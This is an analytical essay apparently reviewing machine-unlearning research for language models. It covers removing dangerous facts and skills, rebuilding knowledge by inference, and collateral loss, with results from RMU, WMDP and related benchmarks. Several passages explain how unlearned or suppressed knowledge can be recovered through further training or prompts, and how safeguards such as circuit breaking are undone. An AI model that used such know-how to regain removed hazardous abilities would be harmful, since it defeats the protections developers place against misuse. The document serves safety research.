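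Facts are probably easiest to remove when few texts mention them and little else depends on them. A leaked password and the flaw in version 4 of the shop program are good examples. But removing knowledge of the flaw may provide little protection, because an attacker could ask the model to examine the program's code and find the flaw again.

### Removing a skill

A skill is an ability that carries over to cases the model has never seen. Researchers have started to target skills directly. For example, Qiu and colleagues describe ToolDelete, Cheng and Amiri's method for removing a model's ability to use a particular software tool. This skill is relatively easy to define, because each tool has a name and the developer can check whether the model still uses it. The skill of finding security flaws is harder to define because it has no such clear boundary.

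Skills can also come from texts that a developer later has to remove. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains its model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to maths problems. If the company must undo this, the right test gives the model new problems and compares its results with those of a model that never trained on the solutions. Failing the original problems isn't enough, because the model may still solve new ones better than it would have without the data. Under the text standard, the model must lose this extra ability even if the developer and its users want to keep it.

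The opposite problem arises with dangerous skills, where the developer wants the skill gone whichever texts it came from. Some critics of unlearning argue that this can't be done without losing beneficial skills as well. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. To prevent a harmful act by removing a skill, a developer must remove a skill that the act depends on.
2. Nearly all such skills are dual use. A model that can write secure code must understand vulnerabilities, a model that can diagnose illness must understand the human body, and a model that can comfort people must understand what makes them vulnerable.
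3. Removing a skill removes it for every purpose.
4. Therefore, a developer cannot remove dangerous skills while keeping beneficial ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. If nearly all skills are dual use, a few are not, and those few could include the most dangerous. The share of skills that are dual use doesn't measure how much harm each skill can do. A developer who could remove only one skill in a thousand would still achieve a lot if that skill was turning a pathogen into a weapon.

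Dual use is also a matter of degree. A skill could have a million harmful users for every beneficial one, or the reverse, and the second premise applies equally to both cases. The critics' argument shows at most that removing a skill has a downside, which a developer can weigh with the expected-value test.

The third premise depends on how broadly one describes a skill. Understanding vulnerabilities is a broad skill that almost every programmer needs to some extent, while writing a program that spreads itself between computers is a much narrower one. A harmful project usually needs several skills, so a developer only has to remove one that the project can't do without and that few other people need. Whether such a skill exists has to be settled case by case. Cybersecurity is difficult because defenders often write working attacks to check that a repair has succeeded.

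The argument also assumes that the model has to serve everyone. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that removes everything except the abilities a developer selects, because nobody can list every harmful request. It reports that models trained this way kept their performance in the chosen field and resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better than models trained with earlier methods. A hospital's model for summarising patient notes doesn't need to find flaws in shop software, even though that skill is valuable elsewhere.

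This solution only works for developers who are willing to give up a general-purpose model. Bogen and colleagues compare such models with personal computers, which people can use for fraud or for writing plays. They point out that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. The critics are therefore right about an important set of cases, those in which a general-purpose model needs exactly the same skill for a beneficial task and a harmful one. In these cases, no method can remove the skill and preserve the beneficial task, so the remaining option is to keep the skill and try to prevent its harmful use.

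### Removing a harmful use

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, argue that safety requires a model to lose the harmful applications of a concept and keep the beneficial ones. They object that earlier benchmarks measure forgetting on one set of facts and usefulness on another, so a method could score well on both while erasing a whole concept.

Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign texts, covering 68 concepts. They started with a public collection of prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses, with harmful responses written by GPT-3.5. GPT-5 labelled each prompt with a general concept that could have good and bad uses, and left out inherently malicious subjects such as explicit bioterrorism. Two graduate students checked a sample of the labels and merged narrow concepts into broader ones, which reduced the collection from 6,732 texts to 2,583. GPT-5 then wrote a benign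 counterpart of similar length and structure for each harmful text. The largest group, cybersecurity, has 302 pairs. In one of them, the harmful request is for a script to steal sensitive user data, and the benign question is how to protect such data on a network.

The harmful texts form the forget set and the benign ones the retain set. Kale and Harris first fine-tuned four models on both sets, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful texts. The models were three sizes of Qwen-2.5 (with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. After unlearning, another model, GPT-5.4, rated the responses to harmful questions for harmfulness and the responses to benign questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. For each concept c, the contextual separation is

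Sep(c) = HelpScore(c) − HarmScore(c)

and the overall score is the weighted sum

CtxtSep = Σ w_c · Sep(c)

where w_c is the share of all questions that concern concept c. Every concept has equal numbers of harmful and benign questions, so the overall score is simply the average helpfulness minus the average harmfulness. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that never said anything useful or harmful would score 0.

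They tested RMU, SimNPO, UNDIAL, and gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO directly lowers the probability of the harmful responses, and UNDIAL retrains the model on its own predictions after reducing the weight of the harmful words. For the smallest Qwen model and Llama, they also trained two comparison models. The retain-only model never trained on the harmful texts, and the refusal-trained model trained on the benign texts and on refusals to all the harmful prompts.

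| Model | Llama: harm | Llama: help | Llama: separation | Qwen 3B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on both sets | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Refusal-trained | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
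| Retain-only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

RMU did best of the four methods on Llama, but its separation was only half that of the retain-only model. Gradient ascent made Llama about as harmless as the original but much less helpful. RMU improved with model size, reaching 0.53 on the largest Qwen model, although Kale and Harris had no retain-only version of that model to compare it with. The best-separated concepts also differed between models. Automation was among the top three for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the bottom three for all four on Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works for a concept in one model will work for it in another.

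The experiment is weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge acquired in pretraining. The original Llama scored only 0.08 for harm, and the researchers' fine-tuning raised this to 0.65, so the unlearning methods were trying to reverse recent training. The retain-only model had not forgotten anything. It never received the training that raised the harm score, and it presumably still knew whatever it had learned about hacking in pretraining. Its score shows that a model can respond well to both kinds of question, but not that anyone can produce such a model by removing knowledge.

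The pairs may also be too easy to tell apart. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the benign ones. Kale and Harris acknowledge that a model could therefore separate them by style, and that the benign texts lean towards defence and education. A question about protecting data differs from a request to steal it in wording as well as purpose. Telling a thief from a security tester would be harder if both asked for the same script.

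Subtracting one score from the other also involves a value judgement. A model that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmfulness gets the same separation score as one that scores 0.5 and 0. That trade-off may be reasonable for some of the moderate harms in the benchmark, such as spam, but it would not be for the catastrophic harms that the benchmark leaves out.

### Whether the model has forgotten anything

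A more basic objection to targeting a harmful use is that removing a use is just refusal training under another name. A model has to know how an injection flaw works to explain how to repair it. If it then declines to exploit the same flaw, it has learned when to refuse but has forgotten nothing. The results from Kale and Harris seem to support this objection, since refusal training achieved better separation than all four unlearning methods. They caution that the comparison isn't like for like, because the refusal-trained model had extra examples and the test didn't check whether it had lost any ability.

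Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, either by changing the model or by adding filters around it. Neither guarantees the other, because a model can retain information that never appears in its outputs, and it can produce something that resembles a work missing from its training data, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse.

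Removal in this sense applies to specific data that a developer can find and leave out before training. Facts and skills are usually what Bogen and colleagues call latent information, patterns that a model picks up from many texts even if no single text contains the whole. They note that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum, yet removing the whole curriculum would be excessive. In most cases, a developer who wants to target a fact or skill in a finished model can only suppress it. *SoK* (2025) calls suppression more pragmatic because true removal often means changing all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful.

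The objection is therefore correct when the harmful and benign uses need the same knowledge, but weaker when the harmful use needs something extra. Explaining an injection flaw to a shop owner doesn't require a finished attack program that avoids detection, so a developer could try to remove the knowledge needed to write one. But the developer would then be trying to remove a narrower fact or skill, and would again face the difficulties of doing that.

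Yoon and colleagues object to calling suppression unlearning, but they agree that it is often enough when the goal is only to control what a model produces. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, users can only send it requests, and the developer can add filters and watch for attempts to get round them. But filters can't reliably identify a user's intent, since a thief who has copied a shop's code can ask for help finding its flaws in the same words its owner would use.

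Suppression is much less reliable when attackers can change the model itself. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues this mathematically by separating a model's final stage, which turns internal activations into words, from the rest of the network. Changing the final stage can almost remove the sensitive information from the output, but it doesn't affect the amount in the activations, which depends only on the rest of the network and stays above zero. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a similar problem in practice. Widely used unlearning methods produced neurons that hid the target knowledge, and further training could bring it back, even when the new data was harmless instructions.

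The developer of an open-weight model can't prevent such training, so it has good reason to remove the knowledge itself where possible, even though shop owners and security testers will lose it too.

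## Whether the remaining knowledge can rebuild what was removed

Even if a developer removes a fact completely, a model may be able to work it out again from what it still knows. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives a harmless example. A model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Critics of unlearning make a general argument out of cases like this:

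1. Facts A and B together imply fact C.
2. The developer deletes C but leaves A and B in the model.
3. The model can reason from A and B to what they imply.
4. Therefore, deleting C alone does not keep C from the model.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they are often only roughly true. Meteorites also form craters, so a crater on Mount Fuji is good evidence, but not proof, that it is a volcano. The argument does not show how much work the reasoning takes, or whether a user would know to ask for it.

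### Three ways to block the inference

A developer who accepts the argument can remove A or B along with C. This works if the model has no other way to work out C, but the model can then no longer help people who need the removed fact for other purposes, such as chemists if A is a standard reaction in drug manufacture.

Another option is to weaken the model's reasoning in general, so that it can't deduce any of the removed facts from what it still knows. But a model that can't put two facts together also can't diagnose a patient from several symptoms or trace a bug through a program, so hardly anyone would want to use it.

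The developer could also try to block only the inference from A and B to C. In principle the model would lose only C, but it would have to learn to combine facts normally with a single exception. Critics expect this to fail because neural networks tend to learn simple rules. They predict, but have not shown experimentally, that the exception would probably be so shallow that it misses unfamiliar wordings or so broad that it damages other reasoning. If the aim is only to stop the model from stating C, refusal training already attempts this, though it has weaknesses.

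### The cheapest set of facts to remove

Removing premises gets more complicated when a model can reach C in more than one way. Suppose that A and B together imply C, and that D and E together also imply it. Let the benefit to legitimate users be 5 for A, 8 for B, 2 for D and 9 for E. These values are invented. Removing one fact breaks a route, but the developer has to break both routes. If x is 1 for a fact that the developer removes and 0 for a fact that stays, the task is to minimize

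5x_A + 8x_B + 2x_D + 9x_E

subject to x_A + x_B ≥ 1 and x_D + x_E ≥ 1.

| Removed along with C | Cost | Routes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | A with B |
| A | 5 | D with E |
| A and D | 7 | None |
| B and D | 10 | None |
| A and E | 14 | None |
| B and E | 17 | None |

The solution with the smallest loss is to remove A and D, which loses 7 plus whatever C itself was worth. Removing only D would lose less, but the model could still rebuild C using A and B, so users would lose D for little gain in safety.

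The answer changes if the routes share a premise. Suppose the second route combines B with E, without D. Removing B then breaks both routes and loses 8 in value, while keeping B would require removing A and E, which loses 14. Removing B is now the best choice, although B was too valuable to remove in the original example.

Further routes can also change which facts have to go. Suppose that, besides the original two routes, someone discovers that B and E together imply C. Removing A and D is no longer enough, because B and E both remain. Removing B and D now loses the least value, a total of 10, and the developer can put A back. If the extra route instead used two new facts worth 6 and 20, the developer would remove A, D and the less valuable new fact, for a total loss of 13. With enough routes, the lost value exceeds the harm that removal would prevent. The developer should then leave all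 the facts in, including C, and rely on other safeguards.

Adding up the values assumes that each fact's benefit is independent of the others. If A and D are two ways of doing the same useful job, users can manage if they lose only one, but losing both may reduce the total benefit by much more than 7.

### Experiments with connected facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it by repeated use of the rules. A method that removes the set U has "deeply" unlearned a fact k if

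k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U means the facts that remain. Wu and colleagues call U minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. There can be several minimal sets for the same target. In the first worked example, each of the four pairs that break both routes is minimal once C is added, although the most expensive pair costs more than twice as much as the cheapest. The definition ignores how valuable the facts are.

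To test unlearning methods against this definition, Wu and colleagues invented a network of 100 people with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They trained four small models on the facts and then tried to make each model forget 55 relationships, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other damage. But on average, none of the four methods removed at least 80 percent of a minimal set while keeping at least 80 percent of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, keeping 77 percent. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, and the models retained birthplaces and jobs better.

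These methods received only the target fact, so their failure doesn't show what would happen if a developer listed the premises too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested this on two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Their targets were 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. One was that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents. They searched each model for chains of facts supporting each target, then compared three forget sets. The first contained only the targets, the second added every supporting fact they found, and the third added only a minimal set of supporting facts that would break all the chains.

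The table gives results for NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set. The score for broken chains is 0 if the model is as confident as before in the supporting facts and 1 if every chain is broken. The other score is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answers as it did before.

| Forget set | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby answers kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby answers kept |
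|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen, but on Gemma it left many of the chains usable. Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma changed four-fifths of its answers about nearby facts but lowered its MMLU score by only about one point. A developer who checked only a broad benchmark like MMLU would have missed nearly all of the damage.

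Wang and colleagues valued each fact by how confident the model was in it, which is a poor substitute for how much the fact benefits people. A model may be as sure of a character's middle name as of a drug interaction that doctors rely on. For dangerous knowledge, somebody would have to supply the values that the worked example assumes. The experiment also measured the models' confidence in the premises without asking them to deduce the targets again. The method became less effective as the list of targets grew. The score for broken chains, averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a field such as virology contains far more facts than that. The drop may have happened because the search missed more of the supporting chains.

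### Whether models combine what they have learned

The argument also depends on whether models put separate facts together. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of facts learned in training that don't appear in the prompt. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) credits the term to Berglund and colleagues (2023) and lists later demonstrations. In one of them, models trained on examples of insecure code described their own code as insecure, though none of the examples included such a description.

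*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered across its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". No document named these places, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. The models could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and choose a typical food without writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips, or stated a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

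The researchers compare the unknown city to a dangerous fact, but the city was easier to infer than most dangerous facts would be. GPT-3.5's earlier training had already covered Paris, so the model only had to connect Paris to a new label. It was also trained on about 5,000 measurements for each place, all pointing to the same answer, and few deleted laboratory results would leave that much evidence behind. Even so, performance was unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them, which suggests the ability grows as models improve.

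*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes such results as inductive, because the model infers a pattern from many observations. The critics' argument depends on deduction from a few known facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested deduction more directly. The researchers taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about invented people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data included the combined question and its answer for 450 sets of facts, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used another 243 sets for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

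The models answered these questions well when they could write out intermediate steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though they recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They could sometimes answer immediately if one of the facts came from pretraining. For example, a model that had just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. They also succeeded when both invented facts had appeared together in a training document or in the prompt.

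More recently, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that still fail at two-step questions despite answering each step correctly on its own, sometimes because later layers don't use the intermediate answer that earlier layers found. But these failures mostly occur when models answer without writing out their reasoning. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning first, so a developer can't count on them to miss a conclusion only two steps away.

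### Rebuilding capabilities from harmless parts

Barez and colleagues extend the argument from facts to capabilities. They argue that a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, so harmless pieces can combine into a harmful ability. A model that has lost one chemical synthesis might find another route, perhaps one that is harder to detect, and one that has lost certain software exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts. They conclude that this inherently limits unlearning, and that it is better suited to removing identifiable personal data than to controlling what a model can do.

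The paper by Barez and colleagues surveys other research and reports no experiment of its own. The studies it cites show that further training can restore unlearned knowledge, but the knowledge may have been in the model all along, in which case the model did not rebuild it from harmless parts. Barez and colleagues describe such rebuilding only as something models might do. They give no case in which researchers confirmed that a dangerous ability was gone and then saw the model recover it by reasoning.

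Their claim is more plausible for software than for biology, because a model can find a software flaw by examining the code. Whether a model could rebuild missing knowledge about a pathogen depends on how much of that knowledge came from experiments. In either field, it makes sense to test, as they advise, whether a model can regain a removed ability indirectly, as well as whether it still recites the removed facts.

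### Replies to the argument

Defenders of selective forgetting can reply that some knowledge forms clusters only loosely connected to the rest. A developer can remove a whole cluster with little other loss if few outside facts support it and little else depends on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of training documents. The researchers trained models from scratch after filtering out documents related to dual-use biology. On a version of the WMDP biology test designed to prevent guessing from the list of options, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, with no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities.

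If the remaining documents had been enough to rebuild the missing knowledge, the filtered models should have scored higher. But the filter removed more than 8 percent of the pretraining documents, which probably contained many of the premises as well as the conclusions. The models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the test did not let them reason step by step. The result is good evidence that broad removal can work on weak models, but it is little evidence about whether a strong model could recover a few narrowly chosen facts.

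Long derivations are also error-prone. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and go unnoticed, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A 20-step derivation then succeeds about 12 percent of the time at 90 percent accuracy per step, and about 82 percent of the time at 99 percent. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) still describes language models as poor at chaining many statements, though only in passing and without measuring it. This reply is therefore reasonable for now, but modest improvements in accuracy would weaken it considerably. Models that check their own work may also catch some errors.

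Other facts can't be deduced, because somebody had to run an experiment to learn them. Nobody can work out from textbook biology exactly which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread among laboratory animals. A model might list the right answer along with a hundred wrong ones, but a user without a laboratory couldn't tell which was right. For biology, this is the best reply to the objection that a model can rebuild what was removed, and it suggests that experimental results belong in a forget set before general principles do. The reply fails if other documents in the training data report the same result.

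Forgetting can be worthwhile even if a determined user could get round it. A user who has to know which facts to combine and recognise the right conclusion gets less help than one who can simply ask. In the earlier invented case of the full laboratory procedure, removal is still the better choice if it eliminates more than a fifth of the uplift. Delay and expense matter most against novices, and much less against a state laboratory that could assemble the pieces itself. EleutherAI, the research group that led the filtering experiment, makes a similarly modest claim about attempts to retrain filtered models in its post *Deep Ignorance*. It expects a well-supplied attacker to succeed eventually and hopes that the models' resistance is enough against attackers with little data.

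### Information supplied in the prompt

A model doesn't need to deduce a missing fact if the fact is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, while the open-book version added the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book ones, so they could still use the removed knowledge when it was supplied.

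The open-book questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, and EleutherAI compares the set-up to a search that always finds exactly the right document. Using new information to solve a problem is harder than finding an answer in a paragraph. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that ordinary models often failed to apply patterns they had picked up from the prompt, although most of the reasoning models it tested did reasonably well. The open-book result therefore shows that filtered models can find hazardous information in a text they are given, but not that they can plan a project with it.

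O'Brien and colleagues were able to prevent this extraction with circuit breaking, a form of further training that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Models with this protection did badly even when the text they were given contained the answer. But the protection would also stop a model from helping a vaccine researcher summarise a paper on a dangerous pathogen. EleutherAI also found that a little further training undoes it.

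For models with search tools, filtering therefore offers the most protection when the removed knowledge is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that a model adds little where search works, since a person could use the search engine directly. The novices in Zhang's trial did much better with models and the internet than with the internet alone. Some of that advantage may have come from knowledge stored in the models, but a filtered model could still explain what a search returns.

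A company that runs its own model can at least control which sources the search tool reaches, and could limit specialised databases to users it trusts. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to any source.

Search also changes the totals in the worked example. Removing A and D gave a total of 7, but if A is in every textbook, a model with search can look it up and combine it with B as before. The developer would have to remove B and D instead, which raises the total to 10, and even that would help only if both are hard to find.

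## What is lost along with the target

Over-removal is the loss of valuable knowledge or ability along with the target. Some of it happens because a forget set includes harmless texts or a filter removes them. Unlearning can also damage knowledge that appears nowhere in the forget set, and most experiments on over-removal measure this second kind of damage.

### Why the damage spreads

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why harmful and harmless tasks are hard to separate inside a model. The tasks share vocabulary, since an engineer who checks a security patch and an attacker who exploits the flaw write about the same system calls. They share internal representations, because the early and middle layers process the meaning of the words, and requests with different purposes become distinct mostly in later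 layers. They share parameters, because a network stores more features than it has neurons.

A short calculation shows how sharing parameters causes damage. Gradient ascent moves the parameters by η · ∇L_forget. To a first approximation, that step changes the loss on some other text by

change in L_other ≈ η · (∇L_other · ∇L_forget)

where the dot between the two gradients multiplies them parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the two texts depend on the same parameters in the same way, the sum is positive and the model gets worse at both. If they depend on different parameters, the sum is close to zero and the other text is safe. A paper on vaccine design probably has a large positive sum with a paper on making a virus more transmissible, and a recipe for bread probably doesn't.

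*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports an experiment consistent with this account. It compares three ways of dividing data into forget and retain sets, which differ in how much the two sets overlap in the original model's internal representations. Every unlearning algorithm tested did worse when the overlap was high, some much more so than others.

### A small average loss and a large local one

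The 2024 tests of RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, gave an early and clear example of over-removal. Li and colleagues applied it to three open-weight models and tested them on WMDP, on the whole of MMLU, and on the MMLU subjects nearest to the target. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. A model that guessed would get about 25 percent right.

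| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr and Yi did no better than guessing on virology questions that Li and colleagues describe as introductory. Scores fell much less in subjects further from the target. Zephyr's fell from 68.1 to 63.2 percent in college biology and from 50.0 to 49.0 percent in college computer science. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much".

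MMLU's overall score barely registers this loss because the test covers 57 subjects. The change in the overall score is a weighted sum,

change in average = Σ w_s · (change in subject s)

where w_s is the share of questions that belong to subject s. If all subjects were the same size, each would have a weight of 1/57. Zephyr's fall of 26.5 points in virology would then lower the average by 0.46 points, and its fall of 20 points in computer security by another 0.35. A model can therefore lose everything it knows about introductory virology and still appear to have lost less than one percent of its general knowledge.

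The average can also mislead a developer who is choosing between methods. On Zephyr, an older method called SCRUB lowered the overall MMLU score to 51.2 percent, which makes it look much more destructive than RMU. But SCRUB left virology at 40.3 percent and computer security at 62.0 percent, both well above RMU's scores. It also left more of the hazardous knowledge, with a score of 43.8 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so it isn't clearly better. A hospital might prefer one of these models and a general-purpose chatbot company the other, but neither could tell which from the overall score alone.

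How much related knowledge is lost depends on the subject. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr. Removing physics lowered the model's score in related mathematics from 34.6 to 29.2 percent, and removing economics lowered its econometrics score from 45.6 to 41.2 percent. But removing international and professional law lowered its jurisprudence score from 71.3 to 37.0 percent, a larger fall than in the law questions the researchers meant to remove. They had picked physics, economics and law because these subjects seemed relatively separate from the rest of the test, so even a reasonable guess about what is separate can be badly wrong.

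One remedy is to report separately how unlearning affects the knowledge closest to the target. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) split the retain set into an adjacent part, closely related to the forget set, and a remote part, and give results for both. Someone still has to decide what counts as adjacent, and for dangerous virology, a vaccine researcher and a secondary school teacher would probably draw up different lists.

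### How damage falls off with distance

RMU's results cover a few subjects chosen in advance. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured the spread more systematically, using Wikipedia passages that were probably in the models' training data. They grouped the passages by similarity into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They then made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B unlearn each of the 100 sets separately, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. They kept the settings the same throughout so that only the content of the forget set changed.

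Before and after unlearning, the researchers measured each model's perplexity on three groups of text: the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics. The table gives the average results for Llama after gradient ascent. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model answered multiple-choice questions about the passages without seeing them.

| Text | Perplexity after ÷ before | Damage ratio | Correct answers (%) |
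|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1 | 61.4 → 52.1 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 0.81 | 57.9 → 54.3 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 0.54 | 59.0 → 56.2 |

The damage ratio compares the harm to some other text with the forgetting achieved on the target:

ρ = ln(perplexity after ÷ before, other text) / ln(perplexity after ÷ before, forget set)

Since perplexity is e raised to the average loss, each logarithm is the increase in average loss. For the same topic, ln 3.80 / ln 5.20 = 1.34 / 1.65, or about 0.81. For other topics, ln 2.42 / ln 5.20 = 0.88 / 1.65, or about 0.54. A ratio of 0 would mean perfectly selective forgetting, and a ratio of 1 would mean the model got worse at everything equally. Both ratios come from the averages in the table, and the average of the 100 separate ratios could differ somewhat.

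By this measure, the damage to passages on unrelated topics was more than half as large as the damage to the passages the model was supposed to forget. The question-answering check found relatively less damage to unrelated topics. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics, about a third of the drop on the forget set. Gradient ascent may have damaged the model's ability to predict wording more than its ability to recall facts. Su and colleagues ran this check for only one model and one method, and caution against treating it as a general validation of perplexity.

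The check also shows that the model had forgotten little. It still correctly answered 52.1 percent of the questions about the forget set, even though its perplexity on those passages had risen fivefold. To bring accuracy near chance, a developer would have to continue the unlearning much further, which would probably do more damage to the model's knowledge of the other topics.

Gradient ascent is close to a worst case because it has no retain term. On Qwen it raised perplexity on the forget set by a factor of 12.85, whereas NPO and UNDIAL raised it by factors of 1.05 to 1.65 across the two models. But in all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other text on the same topic, and smallest on other topics. Unlearning some topics caused wider damage than unlearning others, and some topics were more easily damaged.

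These results may not carry over directly to dangerous knowledge. Fifty Wikipedia passages are a much smaller target than a field such as virology, and Su and colleagues did not test RMU or other methods that act on a model's activations. But the pattern matches RMU's results, in which models lost far more knowledge of virology than of college biology. This pattern is especially harmful for dual-use knowledge, because vaccine researchers and network defenders need the knowledge closest to the target.

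### Predicting the damage beforehand

A developer would like to know about such damage before paying for an unlearning run. Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage ratio from 80 measurements of the texts, including their length, vocabulary variety and similarity. They trained three standard statistical models on 90 of the forget sets, which covered nine topics. They first tested the models by leaving out one topic at a time and predicting its results from the other eight. They then predicted the results for the tenth topic, which they had not used in training.

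The most useful single measurement was the distance between the forget set and the other text, calculated after a small language model had converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The further apart the two sets were, the less damage there was. Features that compare the two sets were generally more informative than features of either set alone. The risk of a forget set therefore depends on which other knowledge is being considered, so a developer has to name the knowledge they want to protect before they can estimate the risk to it.

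The predictions were useful but not reliable. R² measures how much of the variation in damage a prediction explains, with 1 as a perfect score. The best statistical model for each combination reached an R² between 0.53 and 0.87 in the first test, and between 0.58 and 0.89 on the tenth topic. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which statistical model would do best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the best statistical model in the first test fell from 0.87 to 0.50 on the new topic, and another fell from 0.87 to 0.26.

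Su and colleagues recommend using the predictions only to rank forget sets by risk, so that developers know which to examine first. But their evidence on ranking is inconsistent. They report a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both models, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Another comparison in the paper, on Llama, also leaves out one topic at a time but gives 0.59 for UNDIAL and 0.54 for gradient ascent. The method could be a dependable screening tool or only a rough guide, depending on which figures are right.

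The statistical models were fitted to the results of 90 completed unlearning runs, all with the same language model and method, so a developer who has only a handful of forget sets to compare would do better to run unlearning on all of them and measure the damage directly.

### Losses that standard tests miss

Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage because they require the model only to pick a letter. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) uses open-ended questions instead. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set contains no information that would answer it. The study tested RMU and three methods based on gradient ascent or NPO. The forget set for RMU was 200 biology texts from the WMDP collection, and the forget set for the other methods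 was 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as weapons and drug abuse.

To look for lost knowledge near the target, the researchers took keywords from each harmful text and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If the text described mixing two substances to make a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers report that 75.2 percent of the answers received the lowest grade, which usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

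They then looked for lost knowledge further from the target. They trained a separate language model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model answered badly and when the questions were varied, and kept only the questions that earned the maximum reward. The unlearned model's answers received the lowest grade on up to 98.7 percent of these questions, even though the original model could answer them. Because the questions were selected this way, the figure mainly shows that such failures exist and that a determined search can find them, not how often the model fails on unrelated questions.

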